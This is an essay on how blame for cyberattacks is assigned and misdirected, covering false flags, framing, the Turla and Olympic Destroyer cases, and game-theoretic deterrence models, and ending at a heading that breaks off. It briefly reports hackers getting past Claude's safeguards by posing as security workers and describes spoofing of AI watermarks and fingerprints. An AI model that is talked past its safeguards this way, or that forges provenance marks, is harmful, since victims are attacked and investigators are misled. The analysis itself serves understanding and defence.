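# False flags, framing and hiding behind the usual suspect in cyber conflict and AI

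## How blame is assigned after an attack, and how it can be misdirected

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. In cyber conflict it rests largely on traces that the attacker had some control over, so an attacker who expects an investigation can try to steer it. He can plant someone else's traces, or strike where a better-known culprit will get the blame anyway. AI systems raise the same problem, because other people may learn to copy the marks that tie a text, an image or a model to its maker.

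*Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) reports that Turla, a group that most analysts connect with the Russian state, led investigators to suspect a Chinese group of an intrusion Turla had carried out. In November 2012 a European organisation began to suspect that someone was inside its network and called in an incident-response team. Turla saw that it was about to be discovered, used its own malware to install Quarian, a rare piece of Chinese malware, on the victim's machine, then removed its own tools and left. The team found Quarian in contact with servers in Beijing and spent many hours tracing it on the assumption that a Chinese group had broken in. Turla did not control those servers and had no earlier connection with them.

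Outsiders cannot fully check this story because the two researchers, who worked for the security company Kaspersky, warn that legal and commercial limits keep them from publishing all their indicators. They also treat Turla's Russian origin as a common belief rather than their own finding. The Cipher Brief points out that a successful false flag is never recognized as one, so the known cases are a biased sample that includes only those somebody eventually saw through.

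### Hiding, false flags and framing

An attacker can hide behind a suspect without forging any evidence. Every victim has a usual suspect, the actor it would consider most likely guilty before seeing any evidence from the attack. To escape punishment, the attacker picks a victim that this suspect has reason to hit, hides his own traces and relies on the victim's existing suspicion to direct blame at the suspect. Because he plants nothing, investigators can't later catch him in a forgery.

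In a false flag, the attacker makes the operation look like the work of another named actor. An interview from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes several ways a state can do this. It can invent an online persona, such as a hacktivist group with supposed ties to the Islamic State, and have it claim the attack. It can also make the traffic seem to come from whomever it wants to blame, or use malware that analysts already associate with someone else. When the motive is to escape blame, as it seems to have been for Turla, any believable culprit will do, and the harm to that party is a side effect.

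Framing means planting evidence so that a particular rival gets blamed and punished. The framer wants the retaliation itself, and may not need to escape blame. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade worry about this because attackers can watch how governments and companies react to an accusation, then try to provoke that reaction.

The same planted evidence can serve a false flag or a framing, but the forger needs it to do different things. An attacker who only wants to escape blame needs only to create doubt. Turla needed the response team to lose time, and confusing the team would have done that almost as well as convincing it that someone else was responsible. The Cipher Brief argues that many such operations aim to weaken public confidence in the attribution, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. Confusion doesn't help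 an attacker who wants to frame someone, because he needs the victim to be sure enough of one culprit to act, and the forgery to stay convincing until then.

The Carnegie Endowment interview suggests that a state might stage an attack that looks like a clumsy false flag, intending for one capable government to trace it correctly and read it as a signal.

### The evidence, and what it costs to fake

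According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a review of cyberattacks from 2012 to 2024, investigators usually start with the malware and the attacker's tradecraft (habitual tools, techniques and procedures). They then look for the servers that controlled the malware, and combine all this with outside reports and analysis of who would want to attack the victim. The SolarWinds case of 2020, in which attackers hid malware in updates to widely used network software, is an example. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists the evidence that pointed to APT29, a group linked to Russia. The code resembled the group's earlier malware. The intruders stayed quiet for months and used legitimate credentials, which matched the group's habits, and the victims included US government agencies that such a group would want to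 spy on.

The same survey grades each kind of evidence by how well it resists manipulation. The last column of the table below gives those grades. The column before it is based on the cases and on some reasoning about what a forger would have to do.

| Evidence | What it can show | What faking it takes | Resistance, per Rani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network addresses and command servers | Which machines took part, and whether they served in earlier attacks | Little: a hijacked router, a rented server, an anonymising network | Low |
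| Code | Common authorship with earlier malware | A copy of the other group's malware, or a few planted strings; much more for new code in the same hand | High |
| Tradecraft | Habits that run through a whole operation | Steady imitation at every stage | High |
| Language and working hours | Native language, time zone | Little for planted words or altered timestamps; months of discipline to keep another country's hours | Medium for language, low for hours |
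| Motive and choice of victims | Who gains | Attacking the wrong victims, which defeats the purpose | High for victims, medium for politics |
| Secret intelligence | Orders, identities, talk among the attackers | Deceiving a spy or a wiretap that the attacker may not know about | Not graded |

Three authors assigned these grades by judgement, without testing how often attempted forgeries succeed. Some of the grades look doubtful when compared with the cases.

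Code is the clearest example of evidence that can misdirect blame. It is hard to write new malware in another group's style, but an attacker can use a compiled copy of that group's malware, as Turla did with Quarian. Malware also passes between groups when teams share it, departing developers take it with them, or source code leaks. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, forged a link to North Korea by imitating a small technical detail of another group's work.

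Specialists disagree about how reliable command servers are as evidence. Rani and colleagues rank them among the easiest evidence to fake. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade say reused infrastructure is often the most telling sign that a known attacker is back, because servers are expensive to maintain and even rich attackers reuse them. I think both can be right, depending on what the forger needs the server to do.

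Turla's planted program only had to contact an address in Beijing and didn't need a reply. But a forger who wanted to run an operation through another group's server would first have to break into it.

Language evidence is a good indicator of who attacked if the attacker overlooked it, but worthless if he planted it. ICRC (2019) makes this point about metadata in general, such as user names and file paths left in a program. The file alone seldom shows whether the evidence was planted. The Cloud Atlas group left Arabic strings in the BlackBerry version of its malware and Hindi characters in the Android version, either to mislead or because it had borrowed code. An interviewee told The Cipher Brief that Iranian hackers often worked in Arabic when they attacked US banks, and that identifying an Iranian operator took linguists and several intelligence sources.

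An attacker's choice of victims is hard to fake because it follows from what the attacker wants. But an attacker can hide behind a suspect without faking it, by attacking a victim the suspect also targets, and attractive targets draw several attackers at once. Mercenary groups make victims an even weaker clue to the attacker's identity, since their victims depend on what several clients want.

Secret intelligence is probably the hardest evidence to forge, but it is also the hardest to share. Very few states can attribute an attack with high confidence, according to a Carnegie Endowment interviewee. Their agencies often cannot publish their proof without exposing their sources, so a government may be sure who was responsible while its public and allies see only the evidence that is easier to forge.

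AI may be changing how much effort some false flags take. One sign is *Synthetic APTs* (2026), in which researchers had AI agents imitate the tradecraft of five known hacking groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that a model could write scripts in another group's style, but adds that investigators would still have political tensions, motives and money trails as evidence.

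### Four questions about an AI incident

Even without AI, "who did it?" has more than one meaning. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine that an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Which one a decision-maker needs to identify depends on the planned response. Blocking traffic requires identifying the machine, an indictment requires identifying the person, and sanctions against a government require identifying the responsible party.

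An attack that uses AI adds a further party, because the tool has a developer who may have had nothing to do with the attack. There are then four questions to keep apart:

- Which model did the attacker use?
- Who operated it?
- Who developed it?
- Did a state direct the operator?

Who made the tools used in an attack, who used them and who ordered the attack are separate questions, as the case of GreyVibe shows. The security company WithSecure described the group in May 2026. According to SC Media's *AI helps Russian-speaking GreyVibe run five parallel attack chains on Ukrainian targets*, it used ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Ideogram, which are all developed by North American companies. The operators speak Russian and work in the Moscow time zone. Neither fact establishes that the Russian state gave them orders, and language and working hours are among the easier things to fake.

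Anthropic reported a similar case, in which hackers used its American model Claude against roughly 30 companies and agencies. KIRO 7's *Sci-fi meets espionage as cyber criminals use a popular AI platform* reports that the hackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as legitimate security workers, and that investigators believed they had links to the Chinese government. In LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, says that state-backed attackers need access to a strong model but do not need to own one. Few people would blame Washington for an attack just because the attacker used Claude. People more readily blame a state for an attack made with its country's model when that country is already the usual suspect.

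Three kinds of technical mark can help show where a model or its output came from. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into its model's output, for instance by slightly favouring certain words, so that a detector can recognise it. A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's behaviour or weights (the numbers set by training) that helps identify the model or the one it derives from. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that lists the file's origin and edits. Spoofing means using any of these marks to make a detector attribute an item to a source that did not produce it.

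A genuine watermark can therefore identify the model without settling the other three questions. If thousands of unrelated people use the same model, its watermark is almost no evidence of which of them was the attacker.

### Weighing a mark that others can forge

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a suspicion on new evidence. In its odds form, for a suspect A and a piece of evidence E:

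P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)]

The left side is the odds that A is guilty after the victim has seen the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which measure how strongly the victim suspected A beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if A is guilty than if someone else is.

Suppose a mark, such as a coding habit or a watermark, appears in 90% of A's attacks and, by accident, in 0.1% of everyone else's. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.001 = 900, which looks close to proof.

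Now suppose other attackers successfully forge the mark in 10% of their attacks. The mark then appears in their attacks with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.1009, and the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.1009, or about 8.9. The numbers are invented, but a drop this large is typical when forgery is much more common than accident.

| | Nobody forges | Others forge in 10% of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
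| Likelihood ratio | 900 | 8.9 |
| Probability that A is guilty, even prior odds | 99.9% | 90% |
| Probability that A is guilty, prior odds of 1 to 4 | 99.6% | 69% |

With prior odds of 1 to 4, a victim who ignores the possibility of forgery thinks the chance of accusing the wrong party is less than 1 in 200, when it is actually nearly 1 in 3.

A better detector does not fix this. Cutting the accidental match rate from 0.1% to zero raises the ratio only from 8.9 to 9, because forgeries already make up nearly all the false matches. An error rate measured on samples where nobody was trying to fool the detector is of little use once forgery is possible. How often others forge the mark successfully matters more, and it can't be measured from those samples.

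Finding more marks may not help either, because evidence adds up only to the extent that a forger would have to fake each piece separately. Two independent marks of this kind would have a combined ratio of 810,000 if nobody forged. If the forgers copy both together in the same 10% of attacks, the ratio is about 8.1. This is slightly lower than for one mark, since the forgers always include both and A sometimes leaves one out.

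*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes a formal system that separates observations, such as "this malware was compiled on a system using English", from conclusions, such as "it was compiled in an English-speaking country". The system gives each observation a probability with a margin of error, partly because the usual assumption of independence may not hold. It then compares the arguments for rival conclusions. If an attacker has planted a clue, the observation can be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

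The formula also separates the kinds of misdirection. An attacker who hides behind a suspect relies on the prior odds without changing the likelihood ratio. A forger exploits the likelihood ratio, and does best when the victim already suspects the party being framed. At prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A's guilt, even the weakened mark raises the probability of A's guilt to about 97%. Forgers therefore have a reason to imitate the usual suspect, which raises the forging rate for that suspect's marks. This makes the 10% a choice that attackers make in response to how victims assign blame, rather than a fixed number, and game-theoretic models of deterrence treat it as such.

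## What game theory predicts about who is blamed and who is imitated

Game theory studies choices that depend on each other, such as those of a forger and a victim. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and can't be sure which one struck. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, and an attacker who can forge evidence prefers to imitate actors who are aggressive and easy to recognise.

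### One defender, several suspects

The game has n attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets a chance to attack. Otherwise nobody does. Only the attacker knows how much he would gain, but everybody knows how likely each possible gain is. So everybody can work out pᵢ, the probability that attacker i attacks when he has the chance.

The defender then sees a signal s, which stands for all its evidence about a possible attack, such as the choice of target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. Signal s appears with probability πᵢ(s) if attacker i struck, and with probability π₀(s) if nobody did. One signal, the null signal, means that nothing seems to have happened. The defender can see signs of an attack that never took place (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure), or notice a real attack but suspect the wrong attacker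 (a misidentification).

Finally the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. The payoffs are:

- Attacker i gains xᵢ if he attacks. He loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him, guilty or not.
- The defender loses K if anyone attacks it. Retaliating against attacker i gives it yᵢ if he is guilty, and yᵢ − 1 if he is innocent.

The benefit yᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1, so retaliating against the right attacker never hurts the defender, while retaliating against the wrong one always does. The benefit is also smaller than K, so the defender prefers peace to an attack followed by successful retaliation.

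Bayes' rule gives the defender's belief that attacker i is guilty after it sees signal s:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

The numerator is how often attacker i strikes and leaves this evidence. The denominator is how often the evidence appears at all, whether from i, another attacker or a false alarm. The fraction includes every suspect's attack rate, so blame depends on how the defender expects all the suspects to behave as well as on the forensics.

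Retaliating against i is worth yᵢ − (1 − βᵢ(s)) on average, since 1 − βᵢ(s) is the chance that he is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates when

βᵢ(s) > 1 − yᵢ

If yᵢ is 0.25, for example, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. The attackers don't know yᵢ exactly, so for them the risk of retaliation grows with the defender's belief rather than starting at a fixed threshold.

An attacker weighs his gain against the risk that attacking adds. He strikes when

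xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against him after signal s. The formula subtracts π₀(s) because false alarms can bring retaliation on him even if he stays quiet.

### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

Suppose A starts attacking more often and nobody else changes. After any sign of an attack, the defender suspects A more and everyone else less, so it retaliates more against A and less against the others. Attacking is then safer for the others, so they attack more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of a United States that expects attacks from Russia. If China or even France attacked, Americans would probably suspect Russia.

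More attacks overall can also mean more retaliation overall, some of it against innocent parties. That danger doesn't restrain the others, because B can't avoid wrongful retaliation for A's attacks by staying peaceful. The only risk that affects B's decision is the one his own attack would add.

Baliga and colleagues prove that even with this feedback the game has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of attack and retaliation rates at which nobody would gain by changing their own. They contrast this with economic models of crime waves, in which more crime strains the police and a town can end up with either a lot of crime or a little. Suspicion works differently because it depends on how often each suspect attacks compared with the rest. If all attackers double their rates, each is as suspect as before, or slightly more so because false alarms now account for a smaller share of the evidence.

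The equilibrium also narrows the gap between aggressive and mild attackers. If everyone's attacks are equally easy to detect and identify, the most aggressive attacker draws the most suspicion, so he needs a larger gain to justify an attack than a milder attacker does. Baliga and colleagues use this result to criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 decision to concentrate on Russia and China. If the United States threatens only those two, other countries can attack more freely, and their attacks make Russia and China less suspect.

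An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. It holds attack rates fixed, so it illustrates how blame moves but doesn't find the equilibrium. A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. A attacks in 60% of his opportunities and B in 20%. The defender detects every attack and has no false alarms. The evidence points to A in 80% of A's attacks and 30% of B's, and otherwise to B. The defender retaliates against a suspect when he is more than 75% sure that the suspect is responsible, a threshold that Baliga and colleagues also use in one example.

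When the evidence points to A, the defender's belief that A did it is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.54 ≈ 89%

and it retaliates against A. When the evidence points to B, its belief that B did it is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.26 ≈ 54%

and it does nothing. The defender never punishes B, although 70% of B's attacks leave evidence that correctly points to him. A attacks so much that his own misread attacks account for nearly half of the evidence against B.

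If A's attack rate falls from 60% to 10%, evidence that points to B is correct with a probability of 0.14 / 0.16, or about 88%. The defender now retaliates on that evidence, even though B hasn't changed his methods and the forensics haven't improved. This change happens once A's rate drops below about 23%. At A's old rate, any gain made an attack worthwhile for B. At the new rate, he faces retaliation after 70% of his attacks, so the gain has to exceed 70% of the harm retaliation would do him.

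### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that better forensics can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what improves. Fewer false alarms always strengthen it. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones. But if the defender mixes up the suspects, detecting more attacks can eliminate deterrence, as they show with an example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia.

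At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks and attributes the rest correctly. It also misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, attributes another third correctly and mistakes the last third for Israeli ones. Israel uses four fifths of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. Evidence against Israel therefore makes Iran 76% confident that Israel attacked, just above its 75% threshold for retaliating, while evidence against Saudi Arabia makes it certain that Saudi Arabia did. Iran retaliates in both cases.

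Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old attack rates, Iran can now be only about 38% confident that an attack that looks Saudi really is, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt drops to about 62% and it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity and going unpunished, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

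Nobody in this example forges anything, but a forger causes the same damage when he makes his attacks look like somebody else's.

Better identification can also backfire, even with a single attacker. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and that it can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Finding the snippet proves that North Korea is responsible. But an attack from a North Korean server *without* the snippet now looks more like a false alarm than before, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In an example that Baliga and colleagues work out, retaliation after this weaker evidence falls from two thirds of cases to one third, and North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third. They conclude that pursuing certainty is usually a mistake if the goal is deterrence, although it makes each retaliation more accurate.

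### Whom a mimic copies

Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker, the mimic, disguise himself as others. In this version, the probability that an attack is detected and the probability that a detected attack is traced to the right actor both depend on who carried it out. Misleading evidence is equally likely to point to any of the other actors. The mimic decides how often to attack and how to divide his attacks among the actors he might imitate. He wants to minimize his own risk of retaliation.

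Their Proposition 6 is that, other things equal, the mimic copies an actor more if that actor

- attacks more often,
- is easier to detect,
- is easier to identify, or
- is easier to mimic.

Because of the "other things equal" clause, the proposition guarantees that the mimic copies C at least as often as D only if C scores at least as high as D on all four counts. If C attacks more often but is harder to mimic, the proposition doesn't determine which he copies more often. This may be common, since Baliga and colleagues suggest that actors with less sophisticated tools are easier to mimic, and the most active actor may have sophisticated ones.

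The effect of aggression is another case of the hiding effect. If C attacks often, evidence that points to C probably comes from an attack by C.

More surprisingly, an actor who is easy to identify attracts mimics more than one whom investigators often confuse with others, because more attacks are correctly traced to him and a mimic can hide among them. Suppose that C and D each carry out 100 attacks that the defender detects. Evidence correctly points to C in 90 of C's attacks, but to D in only 50 of D's. A mimic has 30 attacks to disguise. If he makes them look like C's, he is behind 30 of the 120 attacks that seem to be C's, or 25%. If he makes them look like D's, he is behind 30 of 80, or 37.5%, so he is better hidden imitating C. These numbers are invented and ignore stray evidence from other actors. An actor whose attacks usually go undetected is also a poor disguise, because the defender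 has seen few of his real attacks.

A distinctive style makes an actor's own attacks easier to punish and gives other attackers more reason to imitate him.

However, imitating C becomes riskier the more the mimic does it, because he produces a larger share of the evidence that points to C and the defender suspects him more when it sees that evidence. He may therefore spread his forgeries over several actors until shifting attacks from one disguise to another would no longer lower his risk.

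Only one attacker can mimic in this model. If several could, each would want to copy whomever the others copy, because evidence pointing to C would then have many possible sources and the defender would have less reason to suspect any one of them. The attackers could settle on C as the favourite disguise, or equally well on D, so the game would have several equilibria. Baliga and colleagues rule this out because they want to know which traits attract mimics. As a result, the proposition can't be applied directly to a world with many capable forgers. There, the favourite disguise might be a matter of habit, perhaps one that started when somebody's tools leaked.

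Their evidence consists of examples, such as Russian operations disguised as North Korean or Iranian. Both countries already had reputations for aggression in cyberspace. The examples fit the proposition but don't test it, because exposed false flags are a biased sample. A test would need a count of whom forgers copied and whom they could have copied, including the forgeries that worked.

### Too many forgeries spoil the frame

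In the earlier example, B's attacks pointed to A 30% of the time by accident. Now suppose that B forges evidence so that 90% of them do, and that the defender knows this. Both attack rates are back at their original values. When the evidence points to A, the belief in A's guilt is now

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.66 ≈ 73%

This is below the threshold, so the defender no longer retaliates against A. B was already safe, so his forgeries mostly protect A.

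| | Evidence points to A | Evidence points to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A attacks at 60%, B at 20%, no forgery | A guilty with 89%: retaliate against A | B guilty with 54%: do nothing |
| A's rate falls to 10% | A guilty with 57%: do nothing | B guilty with 88%: retaliate against B |
| A back at 60%, B forges so that 90% of his attacks point to A | A guilty with 73%: do nothing | A guilty with 86%: retaliate against A |

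The bottom right cell follows from the assumptions, although it looks like a mistake. Once B forges this much, he hardly ever leaves evidence that points to himself, while a fifth of A's attacks still look like B's by accident. Evidence against B then usually means that A did it. A real government would have trouble explaining why it retaliated against A on evidence that points to B, and it would have no reason to do so if A's attacks never looked like B's. In the example, this retaliation means that the share of A's attacks that bring retaliation on him drops from 80% to 20% rather than to zero.

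So far B has only wanted to avoid punishment. A framer also gains when the defender punishes A, and this takes us outside the model of Baliga and colleagues, in which no attacker cares what happens to the others. If B is a framer, he needs the defender's belief in A's guilt to stay at 75% or more. Writing f for the share of B's attacks that point to A, the condition is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.2 f) ≥ 0.75, which gives f ≤ 0.8

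Forgery benefits the framer, B, only while at most 80% of his attacks point to A. Up to that limit, the defender punishes A for every attack that points to A, though at exactly 80% the defender is indifferent. Just above it, evidence pointing to A no longer gets A punished. The defender then punishes A for fewer than a fifth of B's attacks, through the odd inference in the table.

B can't get around this limit by attacking more often. With a 75% threshold, the defender believes attacks that seem to be A's only if A carried out at least three in four of them. If B doubles his attack rate to 40%, he can make only 40% of his attacks point to A before the defender stops believing them, so he gets A punished no more often than before. B can frame A more often only if A himself attacks more. An aggressive rival is therefore easier to frame than a peaceful one, even though the framer chooses his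 target by whom he wants to hurt.

The limit holds only if the defender knows how much B forges. If the defender still believes that only 30% of B's attacks point to A, it stays 89% sure of A's guilt however much B forges. The limit also doesn't constrain a framer who plans to forge once, against a defender that has never seen him do it.

A milder option changes the threshold for retaliating. Baliga and colleagues consider weapons that differ in how much they hurt the attacker and how much the defender gains by using them correctly or loses by using them wrongly. In their model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because a defender that isn't sure who attacked is tempted to use the weaker weapon where it would have used the stronger one.

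A weak weapon has another drawback when it comes to framing. Suppose a mild sanction brings the defender a benefit of 0.1 if it hits the guilty party and a net loss of 0.1 if it hits someone innocent (a loss of 0.2 minus the same benefit). The sanction is then worth using once the defender is 50% sure that the target is guilty. In the example, the defender would now sanction B when it is 54% sure of B's guilt, which was not enough before. But it would also sanction A when it is 73% sure of A's guilt, which was also not enough before, even if B forged in every attack. Mild sanctions therefore make it harder to hide behind a suspect and easier to frame one, though the framer also gains less.

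### Victims who know and stay silent

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender that is certain who attacked always wants to retaliate. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. Its Blame Game has a possible attacker, A, and a victim, B. A may be *vulnerable*, meaning that B can hurt A by blaming it. B may be *knowledgeable*, meaning that B can attribute the attack and knows whether A is vulnerable.

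Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains B an amount g. Blaming an invulnerable one makes B look weak or invites further trouble, at a cost C if B isn't knowledgeable. Doing nothing costs n, for example through public outcry. If v is the probability that A is vulnerable, a B that isn't knowledgeable does better to blame A when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

With invented values of g = 1, C = 3 and n = 1, B blames A if B thinks the probability that A is vulnerable is more than 50%. If a greater outcry raises n to 2, the threshold falls to 25%. Edwards and colleagues don't discuss framing, but the formula suggests that public anger helps a framer, because the victim needs less confidence to blame someone.

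An invulnerable attacker always attacks in this game, and better attribution by the victim doesn't prevent the attack. Even a knowledgeable victim stays silent when blaming the attacker would leave the victim worse off than doing nothing. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which at first neither acknowledged that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility it was building nor blamed Israel. Syria probably knew who had done it, but accusing Israel without punishing it would have shown Syria's weakness.

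The two models explain American restraint toward China differently. Baliga and colleagues think that fear of false flags is a key reason the United States has been slow to retaliate for attacks traced to China, since China's reputation makes it a tempting country for other attackers to impersonate. Edwards and colleagues argue that the United States may know China was responsible but lack a suitable response, because it regards economic espionage as illegitimate and doesn't want to answer in kind. American restraint fits both explanations, so it isn't much evidence for either. The difference matters because better forensics might lead the United States to retaliate if doubt was holding it back, but wouldn't if it lacked a suitable response.

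Edwards and colleagues exclude "false flag incidents", by which they mean cases where B blames A while knowing that A is innocent. Their game still allows honest mistakes, so it can be applied to third parties. If someone else attacks B and B believes that A did it, B blames A under the same conditions as before. A is then the victim and has to decide how to respond. A third party or an accident can therefore break the peace between them only if B blames A and A then retaliates.

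### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists called the deliberate version of this a catalytic war. In such a war, a third country tries to start a war between the major powers, according to a passage from Herman Kahn's *Thinking About the Unthinkable* quoted in *Catalytic War*, a post on a military discussion board (DGreat1, 2008). Scholars studied the idea early, for example in Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

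Johnson writes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many people considered the idea of catalytic nuclear war unworkable. He argues that digital technology is making it more plausible that a third party, even one that isn't a state, could start such a war by setting off a chain of retaliation. Similarly, Baliga writes in Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. He adds that a policy of overwhelming retaliation for any sign of a foreign attack invites this kind of exploitation, especially when distrust is already high. He recommends responding very forcefully when the evidence is good and holding back when it is noisy.

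The formal model ends once the defender has retaliated, so it doesn't cover any further retaliation. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues describe what might happen if everyone could both attack and defend. Suppose B attacks A, and A wrongly retaliates against C. If C works out that A attacked it, C may hit back, and the fighting spreads. If C can't tell who attacked it, C may do nothing, in which case misattribution keeps the conflict from spreading.

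This suggests that a framer who wants a war needs one wrong attribution followed by a correct one. The first victim has to blame an innocent party and retaliate, and the innocent party has to recognise who attacked it. Open military retaliation makes the second step easy. After a covert cyberattack, the innocent party might be as unsure of its attacker as the first victim was, and the framer would get one round of punishment instead of a war.

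Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can announce a binding policy in advance, for instance through a military doctrine. Such a defender should retaliate more often after strong evidence than it would without the commitment, but sometimes less often after ambiguous evidence. The threat of retaliation after strong evidence deters so many attacks that a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. They contrast this policy with Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. Under that rule, the defender would act on evidence as weak as the location of a server, which a framer can easily arrange.

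They also advise the defender to aim its extra threats at the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones. An actor whom others often imitate is a poor target by this standard, because punishing him won't deter the people behind many of the attacks that seem to be his.

### Defenders who exaggerate their strength

A defender can try to deter attackers by saying what it would do to them. Such claims are hard to check when they involve cyber weapons, because revealing a weapon usually lets the enemy fix the weakness it exploits. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies whether such claims can still deter attackers. The details here come from an earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019).

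One game-theory model has a single defender and a single attacker. Only the defender knows whether its ability to retaliate is high or low. The defender claims to be strong or weak, and the attacker decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate.

The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim, either a weak defender would pretend to be strong or a strong one would pretend to be weak, depending on the payoffs. A partly truthful equilibrium can exist, in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes makes the same claim. The defender's claims then carry some information and can reduce attacks.

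For some payoffs, though, the defender does better when its claims lead to *more* attacks. The attacker then strikes more often when the defender is strong enough to punish him, and if most apparent attacks are real, the defender rarely punishes someone who did nothing. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence", and it leads them to ask whether deterrence should always be the goal.

With only one attacker there is nobody to imitate, so the game can't predict who gets the blame. But it allows for an outsider whose attack the defender might mistake for the attacker's, and this gives another way to see what a forger does to deterrence. Let π₁ be the probability of incriminating evidence when the attacker has struck and π₂ the probability when he hasn't. Let r be the defender's gain from a correct retaliation and w its loss from a wrongful one. If everyone knows how strong the defender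 is, and retaliation hurts the attacker enough, he attacks with probability

π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w)

At this rate, the defender is indifferent about whether to retaliate when it sees incriminating evidence. With invented values again, π₁ = 0.9, r = 0.5, w = 1 and π₂ = 0.1, the attacker strikes 18% of the time. If an outsider plants enough evidence to raise π₂ to 0.2, the rate rises to 31%. The planted evidence makes signs of an attack less convincing, so the attacker can strike more often before retaliation becomes worthwhile.

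### Guilty parties who claim to have been framed

Forging evidence does not in itself reduce the mimic's payoff in Proposition 6. If a forgery fails, the evidence points at random to one of the other actors or to the mimic himself, and never shows that somebody tried to forge it. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) objects that cheap-talk games, the kind Welburn and colleagues use, treat deception as undetectable. Its own model adds evidence that can sometimes expose a deceiver. If investigators can recognise some forgeries, they may infer from a failed one that somebody wanted this particular suspect to take the blame.

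The models also assume that the defender knows how often each suspect attacks and, where mimicry is possible, how often the mimic copies each of the others. A real victim has to estimate these rates from past cases, in some of which it may have blamed the wrong culprit. A successful frame makes the framed suspect look more aggressive than it is, which, in these models, makes it easier to hide behind and easier to frame again. The published games are played only once, so they can't show how much this effect would build up over repeated attacks.

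Another gap is that Baliga and colleagues model only the mimic and not what the accused says, although they mention that a state can dodge responsibility by pretending to be the victim of mimicry. They quote P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman, who point out that outsiders have a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers because people suspect China, and that Chinese attackers can use this to deny responsibility.

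In the two-suspect example, suppose that A did attack and that the defender, unaware of any forgery, is 89% sure of it. A doesn't have to prove that the evidence in this case was forged. If he can persuade the defender that 90% of B's attacks point to A, the defender's belief drops to 73% and A escapes. Every exposed forgery in A's style helps him, even if he had no part in it, because it makes that claim easier to believe.

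A guilty A can claim that the evidence was forged, and an innocent A would say the same. Neither loses anything by saying it, so a defender that has already allowed for forgery learns nothing from the denial. Game theorists call this babbling. The denial should work only on people who hadn't thought about forgery or who underestimate it. That could still be enough to protect A, since a government that is sure of his guilt may need the support of a public or allies who aren't.

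Baliga and colleagues suggest extending their model to let the suspects communicate with the defender. Each suspect would say whatever lowers his own risk of retaliation, so asking suspect A about himself is of little use. But Baliga and colleagues note that the defender can sometimes benefit from asking A for information that affects only how it treats the other suspects. In their model, A has no reason to lie about the others because he has no stake in what happens to them, whereas a suspect trying to frame another does have such a stake.

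## Olympic Destroyer: a forged link to North Korea

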